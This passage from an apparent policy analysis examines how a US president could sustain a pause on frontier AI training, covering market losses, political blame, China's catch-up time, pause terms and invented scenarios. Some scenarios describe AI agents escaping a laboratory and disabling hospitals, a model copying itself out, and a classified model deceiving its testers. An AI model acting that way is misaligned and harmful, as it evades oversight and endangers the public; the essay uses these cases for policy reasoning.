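Critics may attack a pause even before a Chinese model appears. In July 2026, New York paused the construction of AI data centers. Although the pause applied to only one state, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the decision "backwards" and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, warned that "China wins" (Bennett, 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*).

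Public companies report their results every three months, and executives could blame the president for each bad quarter. A rival candidate could promise to end the pause on the first day in office. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on the day of his own inauguration in January 2025. If a candidate who promised to end the pause led in the polls, companies would start preparing to resume training before anyone had voted.

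### What a pause would do to the economy

Economists' estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 range from 92 percent to "basically zero," according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Most of the disagreement is about imports. Roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data center is for computer equipment, much of it made in Asia. GDP counts only what a country produces, so the government subtracts the imported equipment.

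Imports of AI equipment can subtract a lot from GDP growth. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. But Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* cites an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off GDP growth in the same quarter. Growth was still 4.3 percent after revision. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, found that imports canceled much of the gain from investment in quarters when imports rose sharply.

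Jason Furman, who was Barack Obama's chief economist, estimates that the AI boom adds 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports that the forecasting firm Capital Economics puts the contribution at about 0.3 points and thinks a 10 percent cut in AI spending would lower growth by about 0.1 points. If the effect scaled proportionally, halving the spending would lower growth by about half a point. A halt to training might lower it by less, since companies would still need data centers to serve their customers. Some other projects could also go ahead, since The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that the boom has been taking construction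 workers and money away from them.

Falling share prices would probably do more damage, because people spend less when their investments shrink. Economists have usually assumed that a household cuts its yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of share value it loses. Baker's *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026) uses that figure and reports that Furman thinks 1 cent fits the years since the pandemic better. The table applies both estimates to three market falls, based on American shares worth about $80 trillion, as Baker's figures imply, and a yearly GDP of $31 trillion.

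| Fall in share prices | Value lost | Yearly spending lost at 1 cent | Yearly spending lost at 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crash of November 2026 | $3 trillion | $30 billion (0.1% of GDP) | $90 billion (0.3%) |
| AI shares lose half their value (invented case) | $13 trillion | $130 billion (0.4%) | $400 billion (1.3%) |
| The whole market falls 30% | $24 trillion | $240 billion (0.8%) | $720 billion (2.3%) |

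The middle row assumes that AI companies make up a third of the market's value. Reich, in *The Bubble Is Bursting*, says their share is larger. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, expects that a collapse in AI investment would almost surely bring a recession and a slow recovery. Furman is less certain, because stock market falls have rarely caused recessions by themselves.

Reich also says that the richest tenth of Americans own more than 90 percent of all shares. Many other people own a little stock, and the Federal Reserve reports that 58 percent of families held some in 2022, counting retirement accounts. Technology companies make up more than half the value of the S&P 500, so a retiree with an ordinary index fund would see the effects of a pause on their next account statement. Traditional pension plans promise a fixed payment, so their losses would fall first on employers and taxpayers.

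Construction workers would lose out later, because companies would probably finish most of the sites they had begun. Layoffs might not start until a year or more after the order, when the next election would be closer. Building a data center takes many more people than running one, and Bernstein writes in *Data Center Moratoria Have A Lot To Recommend Them* that the building boom accounts for much of the recent growth in manufacturing jobs. Bernstein and Bloom (2026) report in *The Data Center Pause We Need* that building unions have already threatened to withhold support from candidates who oppose data centers.

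### Who would get the blame

Trump showed in November how quickly a politician can assign blame for a market crash. The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and Nvidia 9.3 percent two days after the midterm elections, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* Trump wrote that the market had crashed "because the Dumocrats had a big Tuesday," although the new Congress had not yet met.

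In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) think investors were mainly reacting to overspending. AI shares had been falling since October, when the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. If they are right, a pause might only bring forward losses that were coming anyway, but the president would still be blamed for all of them. A president who acted after the bubble had burst would be blamed for much less.

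Trump's approval ratings were at record lows even as the economy grew quickly, Reuters noted in *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise*. After inflation, total wages had risen only 0.6 percent over the year, the National Memo calculates. Voters who had gained little from the boom might not mind much if a pause ended it, but investors, executives and union leaders would, and they have the money and organization to get a president's attention.

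### How long the American lead would last

A president could stop training for roughly as long as the American lead over China before a Chinese company caught up. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, puts Chinese models about 6 to 7 months behind American ones. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American work. These companies train models on the answers of better American ones (distillation), copy methods that American laboratories have already proved, buy training data after the price has dropped, and sometimes steal secrets.

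The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones. Each step up in ability takes several times more computing than the last, so on past trends even a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of only about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to the seven months that the research group Epoch AI finds by comparing models already on the market.

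There is little direct evidence for the 6.5 months. The institute based that figure partly on a few distillation experiments that DeepSeek reported. The ChinaTalk analysis suggests adding about two months to the American lead because American companies often keep their best models private for a while. The headline figure doesn't seem to include those two months. The help from distillation may also be shrinking. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them.

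The analysis concludes that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, since Chinese companies would have less to copy. But it considers limits on companies' computing and delays in releasing models, which are milder than a full halt to training. During a halt, Chinese engineers could still learn from the American models on sale and might catch up in 6 or 7 months. If they relied only on their own computing power, they might need 13 or 14 months. If American companies continued at half speed and Chinese companies didn't slow down, a lead of 6.5 months would last 13 months.

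Chinese AI companies might find it harder to overtake American ones than to catch up with them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese report that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models because copying could close the gap but would rarely let it pull ahead. But a president who ordered a pause would be hurt politically even if Chinese companies only drew level.

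Other estimates of the gap vary by several months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that China's best downloadable models matched American ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, NDTV reported. Mozilla put the gap between downloadable and private models at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives 3 to 6 months and cites an estimate that the gap would almost double without distillation. In late November, after new American restrictions, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow to nine months. A president couldn't be sure whether a halt begun in January would end the country's lead by April or by October.

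Politicians may lose patience with a pause while the United States is still ahead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of China drives the debate more than measurements do, so "get ahead first" can become a permanent objection to pausing. In 2026, before any pause had begun, three times as many Americans thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

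### Choosing the terms

A fixed term makes a pause easier to order but brings a new fight at every renewal. Bernstein suggests that pauses on building data centers should last less than a year, perhaps six months. During an AGI pause of that length, companies could buy chips and then start a bigger training run on the day the order lapsed. A president could at least set the expiry date a few weeks after an election rather than before one.

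An agreement with China would help most, since it would stop the Chinese releases that hurt a president so much. But it would also make the president's reputation depend partly on Beijing. China's leaders could threaten to quit just before an election, and one credible report of cheating might end the pause even if it was wrong. China would also want something in return for stopping while it was behind, most obviously American chips, and hawks would say the president was helping China catch up.

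Congress or the president could decide in advance what would start a pause, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory or doing most of its developer's research unsupervised. A rule is easier to agree on before anyone knows which company it will hurt, and a president who applied it could say that many people had made the decision earlier. However, companies would learn to stay just below the threshold, and the rule might not cover the next danger.

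A law could also set a trigger for ending the pause, as the 1992 law on nuclear testing did. A clause that let American companies resume training once a Chinese model passed some threshold would reassure hawks, but it would also let China end the pause whenever it liked, perhaps within seven months.

### Sharing the blame

A statute would make the pause much harder for the next president to end, and the members of Congress who voted for it would share the blame. The best time to seek one is just after the incident, when support is highest. Even then, a president would probably need 60 senators, and each might want an exemption for a company or laboratory in their state. A later president who disliked the law could still enforce it weakly.

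An expert commission could decide whether a pause should continue, much as Congress has used an independent commission to close military bases. By the late 1980s the United States had more bases than it needed, but few members of Congress would vote to close one in their own district. The commission drew up a list of closures that Congress could block only as a whole, and five rounds of closures followed, the last in 2005. But many of the people who know enough to serve on an AI commission work for AI companies or own shares in them. The commission might recommend ending the pause before the president thought it was safe, and a president who overruled it would be worse off than one who had never created it.

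Respected hawks can vouch for a pause, as they have for arms treaties. A leader needs their support for a treaty mainly until the Senate votes, but needs it for a pause again at every renewal. A hawk who endorsed the pause in January in exchange for extra missile defenses could ask for much more in October, when a new Chinese model is in the news and an election is a month away.

### Paying hawks without restarting the race

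Tighter chip controls are probably the best side payment, because they slow China down instead of speeding up the United States. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented machines provide about a fifth of China's AI computing, and about a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. Each tenth of the rented supply that the rule stops would put China's computing a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028.

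The controls already seem to be having some effect. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That delay might let a president get through one more election before China caught up.

The effect of the US curbs on overseas computing depends on enforcement. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend content, such as videos, which could become a large loophole. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that existing providers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue. The controls may also push Chinese companies toward chips made at home, and The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* says this change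 could be hard to reverse. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls strictly. A president who chose strict enforcement would find it harder to get China to join the pause.

Military AI spending would please generals more, but if it paid for training new models, the race would continue with less outside scrutiny. Spending on repairing software flaws or guarding laboratories against theft would undermine the pause less. Finishing data centers would keep construction workers employed, but it would also let the race restart faster.

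### A hypothetical 12-month halt

This case and its numbers are invented. In early January 2030, AI agents escape from an American laboratory and disable hospitals and payment systems in a dozen states for four days. Several hundred people die. On January 15 the president halts all large training runs for 12 months, while companies continue to sell their existing models. China doesn't join, and its companies are 6.5 months behind. The midterm elections are on November 5.

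The table tracks net support for the same pause order under a hawkish and a dovish president. Net support is the percentage of voters who support the pause minus the percentage who oppose it.

| Quarter of 2030 | What changes | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Voters remember the deaths clearly; some already distrust the dove's motives | +50 | +40 |
| April–June | Fear fades (−5); share prices fall and companies cut jobs (−10) | +35 | +25 |
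| July–September | Fear fades (−5); a Chinese model matches the best American one (hawk −15, dove −25) | +15 | −5 |
| October–December | Fear fades (−5); opponents run advertisements about China (hawk −5, dove −10) | +5 | −20 |

The hawk's starting lead is close to the 51 points Verasight found for a temporary pause in 2025. The losses from the Chinese model are smaller than the 30-point drop in support for limits that a single warning about China caused in the conservative survey. The dove loses more because respondents in the Arctic experiment judged a dove more harshly when China took advantage.

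In the first quarter, AI companies sue both the hawkish president and the dovish one. Doves in Congress support the hawk at once, while critics accuse the dove of using the disaster as an excuse for something the president always wanted. This is still the dove's best chance to pass a statute, but doing so will require agreeing to a large defense bill and winning the support of at least one respected hawk.

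By June the memorial services are over, and retirement accounts have lost value. Executives tell a Senate committee that their best engineers are leaving for companies abroad. Both presidents still have a majority, but fewer members of Congress want to be photographed with them.

Suppose a Chinese model comes out in August, during the pause. A hawkish leader publishes intelligence about its weak safeguards and tightens chip controls, and most of the party stays loyal. If a dovish leader does the same, opponents ask why it took so long, and Senate candidates from the leader's own party start calling for the pause to end early.

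Both presidents' parties lose seats in November. The order expires on January 15, 2031, less than two weeks after the new Congress meets. The hawkish president can probably extend the pause for another six months by making further concessions. Without a statute, the dovish president will probably let the pause lapse and accept mandatory safety tests instead.

If China had joined and kept to the pause, the hawk would have finished the year at +20 and the dove at +5. The date of the disaster matters almost as much as China's cooperation. If the same disaster had struck a year later, the 12 months would have ended about ten months before the next national election. Whenever a disaster happens, the president can choose how long the first order lasts.

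### A secret halt that leaks

A president might hope to avoid these problems by stopping a project that the public doesn't know about. Suppose engineers in a classified government program discover that the model they are training has been deceiving its testers. The president halts the program and tells almost nobody. Share prices don't move and no opponent runs ads about it, but the president also can't recruit endorsers, ask for a statute or win credit.

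Some officials who know about a secret halt will think it is a terrible mistake. Suppose one of them tells a newspaper five months later. Voters learn all at once that their government was building a dangerous system, that the president stopped it, and that the president hid both facts. The test results that would justify the decision are still secret, and the official who leaked the story chose what to leave out. People might believe a hawkish president who called the halt an ordinary engineering delay, but opponents would accuse a dovish one of disarming the country in secret.

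Chinese officials would also learn from the leak that the Americans had stopped, which might tempt them to speed up. They would find out that the United States had been running a secret project, which would give them a reason to distrust any later offer of a shared pause.

The president could reduce the danger by briefing the leaders of both parties in Congress on the day of the halt and showing them the test results. They would find it harder to claim later that the president had deceived them, and a hawk among them might defend the decision. But briefing more people makes a leak more likely, so the president should have a version of the evidence ready to publish from the first day.
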